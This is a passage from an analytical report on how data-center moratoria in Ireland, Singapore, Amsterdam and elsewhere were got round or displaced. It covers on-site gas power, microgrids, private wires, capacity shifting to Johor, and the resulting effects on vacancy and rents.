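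The gas stop left existing contracts in force, as the electricity stop had. GNI said it was "contractually obligated" to connect 11 data centers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gas Networks Ireland will connect 11 data centres to gas grid*. Nine of the 11 are in Leinster, the province that includes Dublin, and the other two are in Munster (Oireachtas, 2024).

Together these sites may take up to 2,100 MW of gas at peak. If that figure is thermal, as GNI's later ones are, engines could turn the gas into about 950 MW of electricity, more than the 875 MW that all Irish data centers drew from the grid on average in 2025. In February 2024, according to the Oireachtas record, GNI also had formal enquiries from 20 data-center sites without contracts. They totaled 8,787 MW, with individual requests ranging from 40 to 1,300 MW. Requests from the 15 data centers still waiting in June 2025 totaled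 about 5,300 MW.

### How much of the gas do they use?

Data centers used very little of their contracted gas in the early years. In February 2024 five of the 11 sites had a gas connection, but fewer than three were burning gas. By June 2025 seven had connections, and GNI had told the government that demand was only a fraction of the connected capacity.

The Currency reported a forecast that data centers' gas use would rise from 477 GWh a year to 2,608 GWh by 2032. The 2032 figure is 14% of what the 11 sites would burn if they used all 2,100 MW of their contracted gas capacity year-round. At 45% efficiency, the forecast gas use would generate about 1,170 GWh of electricity, an average of 134 MW.

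The forecast makes sense if most sites want gas for backup. Peter Lantry, who runs Equinix's Irish business, told The Irish Times that companies often need gas to come off the electricity grid when demand is high. Sites on EirGrid's flexible terms expected to have to reduce their grid use for about 500 hours a year, according to the government's February 2024 answer. A 50 MW site running on gas engines for those hours would generate 25 GWh, compared with the 438 GWh it uses in a year.

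Equinix has one of the 11 gas contracts but had not been able to build its connection because, Lantry said, its application for an electricity connection had been "terminated". For Equinix, at least, a gas contract did not remove the need for a grid connection.

The number of fully islanded data centers is harder to establish. The government had a policy against them but no reliable way to count them, because GNI did not know which of its customers also had an electricity connection and did not ask applicants about other sources of power. GNI expected most data centers seeking gas to have both gas and electricity connections, according to a November 2023 answer in the Oireachtas record.

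| Stage | Irish data centers with on-site gas or microgrids |
|---|---|
| Holding a gas contract | 11, unchanged from February 2023 to June 2025 |
| Connected to the gas network | 5 in February 2024; 7 in June 2025 |
| Burning gas | Fewer than 3 in February 2024 |
| Running without the electricity grid | None known in October 2022; 1 in March 2023, while it waited for its grid connection |
| Microgrids under construction | Pure DC's in Dublin, with two of its three parts due to be fully operational by the end of 2026; five others in Dublin, according to a supplier |

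### The Dublin microgrid

On 11 March 2026 Pure Data Centres Group (Pure DC), a London-based developer, and its power supplier AVK announced a 110 MW microgrid at Pure DC's Dublin campus, which they called Europe's first large microgrid at a data center. A news page in *Powering AI*, from the UCSB Institute for Energy Efficiency, reported that the microgrid was live, but w.media's *Pure DC launches 110 MW data center microgrid in Dublin* (2026) captioned its photograph as a construction site.

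The company's timetable supports the caption. According to Pure DC (2026), the system has three energy centers of up to 30 MW each. The first two will be fully operational by the end of 2026, and the third will follow. The three add up to 90 MW, so the 110 MW presumably includes the battery or other equipment. The first two could supply at most 526 GWh a year, about 7% of what Irish data centers took from the grid in 2025. They would supply less in practice because some engines must be kept as spares.

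Pure DC also intends the microgrid to be the sole source of power only during the campus's early phases of development, and plans to combine it with grid power when a connection becomes available. The one islanded site known in 2023 was also waiting for the grid. Both cases suggest that on-site power gets a data center running years earlier but is a poor permanent substitute for the grid.

Cost is one reason. The microgrid can run on biomethane, a gas made from organic waste, with hydrogenated vegetable oil as a backup, but biomethane can be more expensive than natural gas. Experts cited by The Irish Times expect data center operators to keep wanting grid connections, particularly to cope with swings in demand.

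The project may conflict with the 2022 policy, depending on how long it stays off the grid. If it ran on gas for a few years and then connected, it would fit the government's description of an islanded data center only during those years. If it ran on biomethane, it might not fit the description. The mayor of Fingal, the county north of Dublin city, welcomed the project as climate-friendly innovation in Pure DC's announcement.

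Ben Pritchard, AVK's chief executive, said that companies were building five other microgrids in Dublin and that AVK was working on three of them. He did not identify the sites, and AVK sells the equipment, so the figure deserves caution. These projects face the same shortage of gas contracts. By June 2025 GNI had contracts with only 11 data centers, so any microgrid that uses its pipes probably depends on one of those contracts.

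### Gas that the network can cut off

In June 2026 the CRU proposed new terms for very large gas users. It rejected a moratorium on their connections because that would also block the gas-fired power stations needed when there is little wind, and might deter foreign investors. Under its preferred option, new customers with a peak demand above 50 thermal megawatts would pay a lower tariff for interruptible gas, which GNI could reduce or cut off when the network was close to its limit.

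By August 2025 GNI had 17 pending applications from customers of this size, for a combined 5,466 thermal megawatts, equal to the peak gas demand of six 500 MW power stations. Ten of the applicants already had planning permission. The CRU's category includes power stations as well as data centers, so the 17 are not necessarily all data centers, although a press caption described them that way. GNI calculated that if all 17 connected on ordinary terms, the network could supply an average winter peak, but by 2033 it could be 9% short on the kind of peak day expected once in 50 years. The shortfall rose to 18% in a risk-adjusted analysis.

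Power stations that sell into the wholesale electricity market would be exempt from gas interruptions, but islanded data centers have no grid through which to sell. A large data center that follows the December 2025 rules has to build a plant that joins the market, so its plant would presumably keep firm gas. An islanded data center above the threshold would lose its gas on the coldest days and, with no grid to fall back on, would need stored fuel or have to stop some of its computing.

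Some operators may still accept the terms. Philip Lee suggests that they could postpone AI training runs or move work to data centers elsewhere, and that cold weather would reduce the power needed for cooling. GNI found some willingness to accept them among a sample of applicants. Critics quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Proposed change to way data centres pay for gas* said the change could harm the government's efforts to attract data centers.

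The threshold of 50 thermal megawatts also leaves room for smaller projects, since a plant with 45% efficiency could generate up to about 22 MW of electricity and stay below it. CRU (2026) says the proposal would not change customers' legal right to a gas connection. The consultation closed on 5 August, and the CRU said it would announce a decision in due course.

If the CRU adopts its preferred option, the fuel control that has held back new islanded sites since 2022 would weaken. GNI would keep processing their applications, and a developer willing to accept rare interruptions could get a contract.

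### Private wires

A private wire, or direct line, carries electricity from a generator to a customer without using the public network. It could let a data center buy power from a wind farm several kilometers away, so the generator would not have to fit on the site. Section 37 of Ireland's Electricity Regulation Act 1999 currently requires an applicant to have been refused a grid connection or to be in a dispute about one. A data center that EirGrid turned away would seem to qualify. But the section has stopped all development of private wires, according to the explanatory memorandum to a new bill, summarized by Arthur Cox (2026).

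In December 2025, the Irish government published an outline of its own private wires law, called a General Scheme, and said the bill would be drafted in 2026. The law would permit four uses of private wires, including a direct line from a generator to a customer and supply to a neighbor without crossing anyone else's land. The scheme gives developers no power to force landowners to accept a line, so one owner's refusal could block a long line.

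The members of parliament who examined the scheme warned that large users, data centers in particular, could connect outside the public network while depending on it as a backup, which could raise emissions and shift costs to households, according to the Irish Examiner's *Private Wires Bill must be climate‑proofed, committee warns*. The concern about costs is reasonable, because a network has to be large enough for a customer that needs it only on a few calm winter days, and other users may end up paying for that capacity.

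On 17 June 2026 an independent member of the Dáil, Barry Heneghan, introduced a separate bill. The Irish Times' *Communities and shopping centres could benefit from micro energy networks* (2026) presents it mainly as a measure for local networks, but its terms are broad enough to cover data centers. The bill would drop the requirement for a prior refusal and give the CRU six months to decide each application. The CRU could still refuse a line that would harm the grid or the security of supply.

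Neither proposal was law by July 2026. According to Philip Lee's *Electricity Regulation (Amendment) (No. 2) Bill 2026* (2026), a data center also could not use a private wire to meet the 80% renewable requirement for grid connections unless the CRU decided to recognize it. A developer with no grid connection would still need gas or storage to cover calm days if it used a private wire to a wind farm.

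### Would it have worked in Singapore or Amsterdam?

On-site power would have done little for a developer in Singapore, because the government withheld land and a power plant would have required more of it. Keppel already had its own generation on Jurong Island and still had to compete for data-center capacity. The licenses that parliament approved in October 2026 depend on the power of a site's computing equipment, so they apply no matter who generates the electricity.

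The 2019 freeze in Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer held up building permits regardless of the power source. Between that freeze and Amsterdam's second one in November 2023, a developer with a private plot where the old zoning still allowed data centers could have generated power on site to get round the grid shortage. The developer would have needed gas and would have had to deal with the Dutch limits on nitrogen pollution, since gas engines emit nitrogen oxides. If Pure DC is right that it was the first in Europe to complete a large system of this type, nobody had done so there by March 2026. The company names the Netherlands as a target market.

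Amsterdam's 2025 ban might not cover a large data center that generates all its own power and has no grid connection. A court could read the ban's 5 MVA threshold as connection capacity, which is what the similar threshold in North Holland's strategy refers to. The city would probably reply that the threshold is meant to measure the size of the center. A rule based on total electrical demand would avoid the dispute.

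### New York and Texas

The 2026 Texas pause applies to approvals for grid connections and leaves out sites that supply their own power. Developers who can get gas and equipment may continue, so the pause could encourage more on-site generation, as the Irish restrictions did. It may still protect the grid, because a site cut off from the grid takes no power from it, but it is much less suited to limiting the total power that data centers use.

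In July 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a one-year ban on building data centers that use 50 MW or more, the first statewide moratorium in the United States, according to The Journal. If the 50 MW counts a site's total demand, as that description suggests, a developer cannot avoid the ban by generating power with gas engines. Building a 49 MW center would be an easier way around it, and a company might try to place several next to each other, which Ireland's rules prevent.

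### Which controls on-site power defeats

| Point of control | Where governments used it | Can on-site power get round it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Ireland, Texas | Yes, if the developer can get fuel |
| Gas connection | Ireland, informally from 2022 | Not with piped gas; stored or delivered fuel remains possible |
| Land | Singapore | No |
| Planning or construction | Amsterdam, Haarlemmermeer, New York | No, unless the rule defines a data center by its grid connection |

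Ireland's was therefore the only one of the three moratoria that developers could clearly get round with on-site power, and the government largely closed that route within eight months by having GNI stop new contracts. Developers who had already signed gas contracts kept them. So far on-site generation has undone little of the restriction, since fewer than three sites were burning gas more than two years after the restriction began. That may change once the Dublin microgrids are running and the CRU has decided whether to let more data centers use gas.

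A limit on the power that data centers draw would have to include the power they generate themselves. Grid meters don't measure that power, but gas meters can reveal it. A site running 60 MW of gas engines all year would burn about 1,170 GWh of gas, which Gas Networks Ireland (GNI) would record and bill. Fuel delivered by truck would be harder to track, though supplying a site that size would take thousands of deliveries a year.

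## Where did the blocked capacity go?

Companies have probably responded to the three moratoria more often by building elsewhere than by generating power on site. The displacement ratio measures this shift as the extra capacity that companies build elsewhere because of a limit, divided by the capacity that the limit prevents at home. If a limit prevents 100 MW in one city and leads companies to build 60 MW more elsewhere, the ratio is 0.6 and total capacity falls by only 40 MW. At a ratio of 1, the total does not change. The ratio can exceed 1, for example if a company that moves to cheaper land builds more than it had planned.

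Both numbers are estimates because they depend on what companies would have built without the limit, and errors in the two can compound. If the true figures are 60 MW and 100 MW, and each estimate could be off by 25% in either direction, the estimated ratio could be anything from 0.36 (45 ÷ 125) to 1.0 (75 ÷ 75).

Live capacity, meaning capacity in buildings ready for use, is a better basis for either number than announced projects, since developers announce far more than they build.

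### Johor's growth since 2020

Singapore's case is the strongest of the three because most of the capacity that left had an obvious place to go, the Malaysian state of Johor across a narrow strait. Johor had almost no data-center capacity in 2020, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies. By July 2026 it had 1,110 MW, nearly as much as Singapore's 1,118 MW, according to figures from the property consultancy Knight Frank reported in Business Today's *Johor Propels Malaysia In Asia Pacific As The Region’s Largest Data Centre* (2026). The consultancy JLL's *APPD Market Report Article* (2025), the data company DC Byte's *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025) and Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Forecast Report 2026* (2026) give figures for the period in between.

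| Date | Live capacity in Johor (MW) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 | JLL |
| 2024 | 397 | AMRO |
| Mid-2025 | 487 | DC Byte |
| 2025, full year | 872 | Knight Frank |
| July 2026 | 1,110 | Business Today |

The firms count capacity differently, so the changes from one row to the next are unreliable. The table implies that capacity more than doubled between 2024 and the end of 2025, but W.Media's *Malaysia and India top growth as power availability redraws data center footprint* (2026) reports that the consultancy CBRE put growth in 2025 at 53%. Still, differences in method cannot explain a rise from 10 MW to about 1,100 MW.

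Planned capacity grew even faster. DC Byte's *Data Centres in Johor* (2024) counted nearly 1,600 MW of live and planned capacity, 100 times the total five years earlier. By mid-2025 the total was 5,775 MW, with 60% of it at an early stage. Much of this may never open. At the end of 2024, Malaysian data centers had electricity contracts for 5.9 GW but used 405 MW, or 7%, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026).

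Many of the companies that built in Johor had also wanted space in Singapore. All four winning bids in Singapore's 2023 competition came from companies that have also built in Johor. In early 2024, Bridge Data Centres, backed by the investment firm Bain Capital, had 69% of Johor's live capacity. The Chinese operator GDS had 23% and Singapore's Keppel had 4%. Microsoft, ByteDance and Equinix have since opened their first centers in the state, and AirTrunk has a large campus there.

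Some tenants and buyers also come from Singapore. Sea, a Singapore internet group, is the anchor tenant of a major Johor data center. A subsidiary of Singapore's Digital Edge was among the data-center developers involved in large land sales there in the second quarter of 2026, according to EdgeProp's *Johor leads Apac data centre boom, Malaysia tops construction*.

Batam, an Indonesian island just south of Singapore, has attracted much less. DC Byte counted 8 MW in operation there in mid-2025 and 455 MW planned. Firmus Technologies has since proposed a 360 MW AI data center on the island.

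### Did the pause cause it?

Most observers think at least some of the capacity blocked in Singapore went to Johor, Malaysia. Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) describes Johor as the "overwhelming, $35 billion beneficiary" of Singapore's moratorium. AMRO's economists write more cautiously that the pause "helped boost" investment. In W.Media's *Johor data centers 99% taken up*, Knight Frank's analysts attribute the shift to Singapore's planning controls and conclude that Johor took most of the overflow. These are judgments by analysts and journalists, and several rely on the same few data firms. A company's statement that it built in Johor because Singapore had no room would be better evidence, but companies have little reason to publicize that they were turned down.

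Cheap power and land are the main rival explanation. AMRO finds that Malaysia has the lowest average electricity price among Southeast Asia's five large economies. Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* (2026) reports that Singapore is the second most expensive place in the world to build a data center, at US$14.53 per watt. Water Technology's *Malaysia to restrict data center permits* reports that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has complained of data centers "built merely to take advantage of cheaper water and energy costs".

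Malaysia's cost advantage doesn't explain why Johor's data centers were built when they were, because it probably existed well before 2019, when Johor had almost none. It also doesn't explain why companies chose Johor over other parts of Malaysia. The Klang Valley, around Kuala Lumpur, has hosted data centers since the 1990s, and companies there could claim the same federal incentives and buy power on broadly the same terms. In 2024 it had 37 data centers totaling 107 MW, while Johor had 12 totaling 397 MW.

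Johor's distinctive advantage over the Klang Valley is being close to Singapore and its undersea cables and skilled workers. That would have attracted some companies even without Singapore's moratorium, but it had attracted very few by 2020. Batam is also close to Singapore but grew little, so proximity alone was not enough. Johor also had available power and land, and a government that wanted the industry.

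Like cheap power, tax terms do not explain why data centers went to Johor rather than elsewhere in Malaysia. One Malaysian scheme offers new data-center companies either an investment tax allowance of 60% or 100% of capital spending or a special income tax rate of 10% or 15%, but AMRO describes these incentives as national. Johor's special economic zone with Singapore began only in January 2025, when Johor already had about 400 MW of data-center capacity.

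Global demand better explains the scale of the growth. Data-center capacity in the Asia-Pacific region grew 19.3% a year from 2019 to 2024, according to The Sun's *Singapore-Johor corridor among top three emerging global AI powerhubs* (2025). At that rate, Johor's 10 MW would have grown to only 24 MW in five years, but a percentage means little when the starting point is almost zero. The AI boom also came after Singapore reopened in 2022, and more than 700 of Johor's 1,110 MW opened after 2024. Companies might have built many of those large sites in Malaysia even if Singapore had never stopped releasing land.

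Chinese demand and displacement from Singapore overlap as explanations for Johor's growth. AMRO notes that the technology split between the United States and China has made Malaysia attractive as neutral ground, and Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in Johor. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company named Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center. But GDS and ByteDance, both Chinese, won space in Singapore in 2023, so at least some Chinese companies in Johor would have preferred to build more in Singapore.

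A new American rule may show how much of Johor's demand is Chinese. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) reports that the rule, which had not taken effect by mid-November 2026, would require US licenses to export advanced AI chips to Malaysia and four other countries, including Singapore. It would also require licenses for data centers that provide large amounts of remote computing to companies headquartered in China.

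There is strong evidence that Singapore's pause moved data-center capacity to Johor. The timing fits, Johor is next to Singapore, and many of the companies are the same. The amount that moved is far less certain.

### Estimating the ratio for Singapore

Singapore's earlier approvals give an estimate of the capacity it lost. Before the pause, the government approved an average of about 154 MW a year over five years and about 108 MW a year over ten. A data center takes up to three years to build, so projects that would have won approval between 2019 and 2022 would mostly have opened by the end of 2025. At those two rates, four years of missing approvals come to about 620 MW and 430 MW.

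Johor added about 862 MW of data-center capacity between 2021 and 2025, based on figures from JLL and Knight Frank. The ratio of displaced to blocked capacity depends on how much of this growth Singapore's pause caused.

| Share of Johor's growth due to the pause | Extra capacity in Johor (MW) | Ratio if Singapore lost 620 MW | Ratio if Singapore lost 430 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 216 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
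| 50% | 431 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 862 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

One way to choose a share is by opening date. Companies had opened about 390 MW of the new capacity by 2024, and they probably committed to most of it while Singapore was closed or had just begun its pilot competition. If those 390 MW moved because of the pause and the rest did not, the share is 45% and the ratio is between 0.6 and 0.9.

This rough guess could be wrong in either direction. Some early projects would have chosen Johor anyway. Some later ones may have moved because Singapore's two competitions released too little space for a hyperscale campus. AMRO similarly argues that Singapore's terms since 2022 may suit smaller operators but are less feasible for hyperscale companies.

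### How a comparison can count the same megawatts twice

Economists have a more formal method, difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unrestricted city's growth from the change in a restricted city's.

Singapore approved 154 MW a year before the pause. Its computing capacity then rose from about 1,000 MW in 2021 to 1,110 MW in 2025, or about 22 MW a year, which is 132 MW a year less. Johor added at most 2 MW a year before 2021 and about 172 MW a year afterward, a rise of 170 MW. The method therefore attributes a loss of about 300 MW a year (132 + 170) to the pause. The inputs are imperfect, since approved capacity is not the same as opened capacity and the two Singapore totals come from different counts.

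The result is suspicious because it is almost twice what Singapore approved each year before the pause. The likely reason is that the method counts a project twice if it moves from Singapore to Johor. If the pause prevents P megawatts a year in Singapore and the displacement ratio is d, Johor gains d × P. The method's estimate is then P × (1 + d), while the real reduction across the two places is P × (1 − d).

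| Displacement ratio | Prevented in Singapore (MW a year) | Real reduction across both places (MW a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 0 |

The same 300 MW is therefore consistent with the pause cutting the region's growth by 300 MW a year or not cutting it at all. The first is hard to believe because it implies that Singapore would have added about 320 MW a year without the pause, twice its earlier pace.

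Even the corrected figures are probably too high. Johor also grew for reasons that Singapore did not share, such as cheap power, and the method wrongly treats these reasons as if they applied to Singapore too. Comparing Singapore with a more distant city would reduce the double counting, but that city would be less like Singapore.

### Malaysia imposes limits of its own

Johor now faces some of the shortages that led Singapore to act. In April 2024 the state set up a committee to check each proposed data center's need for power and water, according to The Straits Times' *Johor won’t sacrifice people’s well-being for data centre investments* (2026). The state rejected about 30% of the applications it received between June and October that year, mostly because operators had not shown they would use resources sustainably. AMRO estimates that every 100 MW of data-center capacity needs about 4.2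 million liters of water a day for cooling.

The federal government also turned away some data centers unrelated to AI. In February 2026 Anwar told parliament that Malaysia had been limiting them for almost two years and had stopped all new applications for them, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia freezes new non-AI data centres over power and water concerns* (2026). This is a moratorium on one type of data center, and Malaysia still approves AI projects. A federal task force had approved 27 projects by July 2026, 16 of them in Johor, but only one was operating, according to *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026).

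Johor has banned the two most water-intensive types of data center and set a maximum PUE of 1.8, far looser than the 1.25 in Singapore's second competition. The ban probably won't reduce total capacity much, because developers can switch to designs that use less water. Residents' opposition may matter more over time. In February 2026 people in southern Johor protested against a 300 MW complex, partly because of its possible effect on water supplies.

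Malaysia now also penalizes companies that reserve power and don't use it. According to The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite*, operators must declare their power demand each year and pay RM8.50 (about US$2.07) per kilowatt per month if they use less than 85% of the declared amount during their first four years. Data centers used 850 MW of the 1,550 MW approved in 2025, or 55%. If the penalty applies to the shortfall below 85%, an operator that declared 100 MW and used 55 MW would pay for 30 MW, or about US$62,000 a month.

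The penalty discourages speculative requests, but it also gives companies a reason to use more electricity, which would undermine a government's effort to hold down consumption.

These limits may push some projects farther from Singapore. An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters, in the story Khaleej Times carried, that his firm was already seeing more inquiries about Thailand. Johor's grid could do the same. TechRepublic reports that the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that transmission lines, not power plants, were becoming the main constraint on the state's growth.

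### Dublin's growth is going elsewhere

Evidence for displacement from Dublin is newer and less direct. In July 2026, The Irish Times reported on a DC Byte study that concluded Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were "all pivoting away from Dublin", with Microsoft looking to the Nordic countries instead. The study found that the large cloud companies still needed capacity in the city but no longer planned their future growth around it.

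These are DC Byte's conclusions about the companies, and the newspaper quotes no announcement from any of the three. The conclusions do fit Knight Frank's forecasts, in which Dublin grows more slowly than any other large European market. The table's last column uses Knight Frank's *Data Centre Atlas 2026* (2026).

| Market | Live in 2025 (MW) | Forecast for 2027 (MW) | Growth | Planned capacity as a multiple of live capacity |
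|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 1,396 | 2,429 | 74% | 3.9 |
| Paris | 703 | 1,215 | 73% | 4.1 |
| Frankfurt | 868 | 1,168 | 35% | 2.6 |
| Amsterdam | 582 | 756 | 30% | 0.9 |
| Dublin | 1,266 | 1,421 | 12% | 1.3 |
| Milan | 186 | 490 | 163% | 15 |
| Madrid | 250 | 495 | 98% | 4.3 |

Amsterdam and Dublin have the least planned capacity relative to what they already operate, as they did in the figures that Song and colleagues compiled. Finland has the most, with 7,498 MW planned, 18 times the 417 MW in operation.

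The table cannot show that Dublin's projects went to any of these places. If Dublin grew as fast as Frankfurt, it would add about 440 MW by 2027 instead of 155 MW. That difference of about 280 MW would be only 12% of what the other five markets without a moratorium are due to add, and each has its own reasons to grow. Knight Frank attributes Finland's appeal to cheap renewable power, and Paris's to abundant low-carbon electricity and government support for AI.

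These markets have restrictions too. A new grid connection in the busiest parts of west London can take five to ten years or more. In Spain, more than 80% of the connection points on the grid are full, and in Germany a new data center must meet a PUE of 1.2. A company that leaves Dublin because its grid is full may therefore face a similar wait in London or Madrid, and some of the capacity planned there will not open on time.

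Little capacity has moved elsewhere within Ireland. Nearly all of the country's data centers are still around Dublin, although the December 2025 rules direct large new ones elsewhere. According to The Irish Times, a planned €1 billion center in Westmeath, in the midlands, has stalled.

Much of the displacement from Dublin has probably not happened yet, because companies with old contracts kept expanding there during the moratorium. Those without contracts would have had to wait years for a grid connection anyway, so the sites they are now planning in other countries may not open until close to 2030. About 10% of Dublin's colocation space is empty, compared with 1.6% in Frankfurt, which suggests some companies that could rent space in Dublin are choosing not to.

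There is moderate evidence that large companies are planning their growth outside Ireland, but weak evidence for any particular displacement ratio. According to DC Byte, Ireland's low corporate tax, skilled workers and business ties with the United States still attract them. The grid is therefore a likely reason for the change, but the AI boom has also sent companies looking for cheap power and land across Europe.

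### Amsterdam's demand spread across Europe

Amsterdam's live data-center capacity grew more slowly after its restrictions. According to Knight Frank, it grew 17% a year before what the firm calls the second moratorium, in 2022, and 9% a year afterward. In 2022 it grew 1%. Knight Frank probably means the national freeze on hyperscale sites of February 2022, since the city's own second freeze came in late 2023. Most data centers in Amsterdam were too small to be covered by the national freeze, though.

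Amsterdam had 582 MW in operation in 2025. Working back from that figure to 2022 and then applying growth of 17% a year gives about 720 MW for 2025. The gap of about 140 MW is a rough ceiling on the capacity that the limits had pushed elsewhere by then, and it is too small to detect among the thousands of megawatts in other European markets. The 582 MW figure, from Knight Frank's forecast, is also doubtful because Knight Frank's atlas gives 829 MW for the same year.

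People in the industry say that demand moved abroad. The Dutch Data Center Association concluded in a 2024 report, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, that the moratorium caused international demand to "drop strongly and move to other locations across Europe". This was especially true of wholesale space, which companies rent in large blocks. CBRE's Andrew Jay said that the large cloud companies, which account for 85% to 90% of new capacity in any quarter, were looking elsewhere. Amsterdam added 62 MW in 2023, less than any of its four main rivals. London, the next lowest, added 82 MW.

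The 2019 freeze in Amsterdam covered two municipalities. Edgar van Essen, who runs the Amsterdam operator Switch Datacenters, estimated that they made up less than a fifth of the area, but said the headlines led American companies to believe that all of Amsterdam had closed. If he is right, some companies left places where they could still have built, and a limit might displace more capacity than it blocks.

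However, in June 2021 the association had described a quick market recovery (Dutch Data Center Association, 2021). Operators had added 51 MW in Amsterdam in 2020, during the freeze and just after it, and CBRE expected a record 71 MW in 2021. Work on much of this capacity had probably begun before the freeze. The association was trying to attract investors in 2021 and opposing new limits by 2024, so it had a reason to emphasize recovery first and damage later.

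Some growth moved elsewhere in the Netherlands. In 2021 companies planned another 211,000 square meters of data-center floor space, more than a third of it outside the Amsterdam region. Google broke ground on a €600 million center in the northern province of Groningen in April 2024. Knight Frank links that expansion to the lack of capacity in Amsterdam, but Google already had a large data center in the province before the freeze, so it might have expanded there anyway. Meta's abandoned plan for Zeewolde shows that moving to another Dutch town did not guarantee acceptance.

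The slowdown in Amsterdam and the industry's statements are moderate evidence that some demand moved elsewhere. The evidence of where it went is weak, and the full grid would have driven many of the same companies away even without the moratorium.

### What stayed, and why

Distance affects which computing can move. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a 30 km cable between Singapore and Johor adds about 0.3 milliseconds to a round trip. A round trip between Dublin and Finland, about 2,000 km apart, takes at least 20 milliseconds. Johor can therefore replace Singapore for most purposes, but Finland can replace Dublin only for work that tolerates a delay, such as training AI models. This may be the main reason displacement is much easier to see in Singapore's case.

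Some work stayed in Singapore even though Johor is close. DC Byte's analysts expect financial services, high-security computing and work that needs dense network connections to remain in Singapore, while power-intensive AI training may move to neighboring countries. Many companies now keep a base in Singapore and expand in Johor or Batam. Each of Singapore's competitions drew 20 or more proposals, which suggests that demand there persists.

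Amsterdam's advantage is its internet exchange, where networks connect directly to one another. The consultants behind the region's forecast thought that about 60% of new demand had to be near the exchange, which implies that at most about 40% could easily have moved. In 2026 developers were building 95 MW at eight sites in Amsterdam, all of them expansions of existing data centers, and Knight Frank still considers the city the preferred Dutch location.

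Demand stays in Dublin mainly because of the cloud regions already there. A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area that a company operates as a single location. The buildings have to be close together because the company copies customers' data between them, so that a failure in one does not lose it. As customers in a region use more computing, the company has to add capacity near the existing buildings or persuade customers to move. This explains how Microsoft and Amazon could still need space in Dublin while planning their next regions in other countries.

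Far more capacity could probably move than has moved so far. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) models companies putting new data centers wherever power, water, land and fiber are most favorable and sending the computing there over the network. It estimates that by 2030 this could bring online more than 95% of the data centers that would otherwise be waiting for a grid connection. The preferred locations are Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula. The model picks sites to minimize global costs, but real companies also have to consider their existing leases, their staff, and customers who want their data in a particular country.

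## How did the industry respond in prices, lobbying and design?

The pause made space hard to rent for companies that had to stay in Singapore. Colocation owners charge mainly for the power a customer reserves, so brokers quote monthly rents per kilowatt (kW), excluding electricity. Most published figures come from CBRE, a property broker that earns fees when clients lease or buy space. Its forecasts need some caution because it benefits if customers think space is running out. CBRE (2025) expected vacancy, the share of space left unrented, to fall below 6% in Europe's five main markets. In early 2026 it was still 7.3% in the four largest, according to CBRE's *Global Data Center Trends 2026* (2026).

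The table uses data from that report and CBRE's *Global Data Center Trends 2023* (2023), along with CBRE figures in PropertyGuru's *S’pore retains status as Asia Pac’s biggest data centre market* (2018) and ITPro's *AI demand and power shortages placing pressure on European data center capacity*. The 24% for Amsterdam comes from a CBRE review of the Dutch market, and its date is approximate.

| Period | Singapore vacancy | Singapore rent per kW per month | Amsterdam vacancy |
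|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 9% | $282–326 | – |
| About 2019 | – | – | 24% |
| Early 2023 | Under 2% | $300–450 | 19.4% |
| Early 2024 | 1% | $315–480 | 11.5% |
| Early 2025 | – | – | 9.7% |
| Early 2026 | 2% | $330–475 | 9.4% |

Singapore's data centers were already fairly full before the pause. By 2022 the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, a CBRE competitor, also put vacancy below 2%, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore Tops APAC Data Centre Markets in 2022*. In early 2023 less than 4 MW was available in the city, too little for a customer that needed 5 MW.

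If both figures are in US dollars, the midpoint of the rent range rose by about a third between 2017 and 2026, hardly more than inflation. But PropertyGuru, a Singapore site, gave only a dollar sign, and if it meant Singapore dollars, the rise was more than 70%.

Since 2023, rents have risen faster in Tokyo, which had no moratorium, than in Singapore. CBRE's figure for Tokyo rose 40%, from around $200 in early 2023 to $280 in early 2026, while the midpoint of its range for Singapore rose 7%, from $375 to $403. Singapore is still the most expensive Asia-Pacific market that CBRE covers, but Johor probably limits how much further its rents can climb, because customers who can move their work across the strait will pay only so much to stay.

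Almost a fifth of Amsterdam's colocation capacity was still vacant in early 2023, years after its first freeze, which fits the earlier evidence that the 2020 budgets were loose. Vacancy then fell quickly, and operators added no capacity in the year to early 2025, according to CBRE. But vacancy in Paris, which had no moratorium, also fell that year, from 16.1% to 7.7%. Amsterdam's 9.4% vacancy is now the highest of the four largest European markets, and its rents are no higher than Frankfurt's, the highest of the four at $235–265. The limits may have held back Amsterdam's supply, but they have not made space there unusually scarce or expensive.

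The evidence is thinnest for Dublin, where cloud companies own many of the sites and do not rent them out, and brokers often report the city only as part of a group. CBRE put vacancy across the five main European markets, including Dublin, at 9.8% in mid-2024, according to DCNN. Knight Frank's atlas gives about 10% for Dublin alone, but another Knight Frank report describes vacancy in all five cities as extremely low, according to W.Media's *FLAP-D struggling with limited DC vacancy* (2025). The firms also disagree about Frankfurt, where Knight Frank puts vacancy at 1.6% and CBRE at 5%. Without a record of Dublin rents over time, nobody can tell whether the moratorium raised them.

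### Who gains from a fixed supply

Higher rents normally attract new buildings, which bring rents back down. A moratorium blocks that construction, so rents rise until enough customers give up or go elsewhere, and the owners of existing buildings keep the increase.

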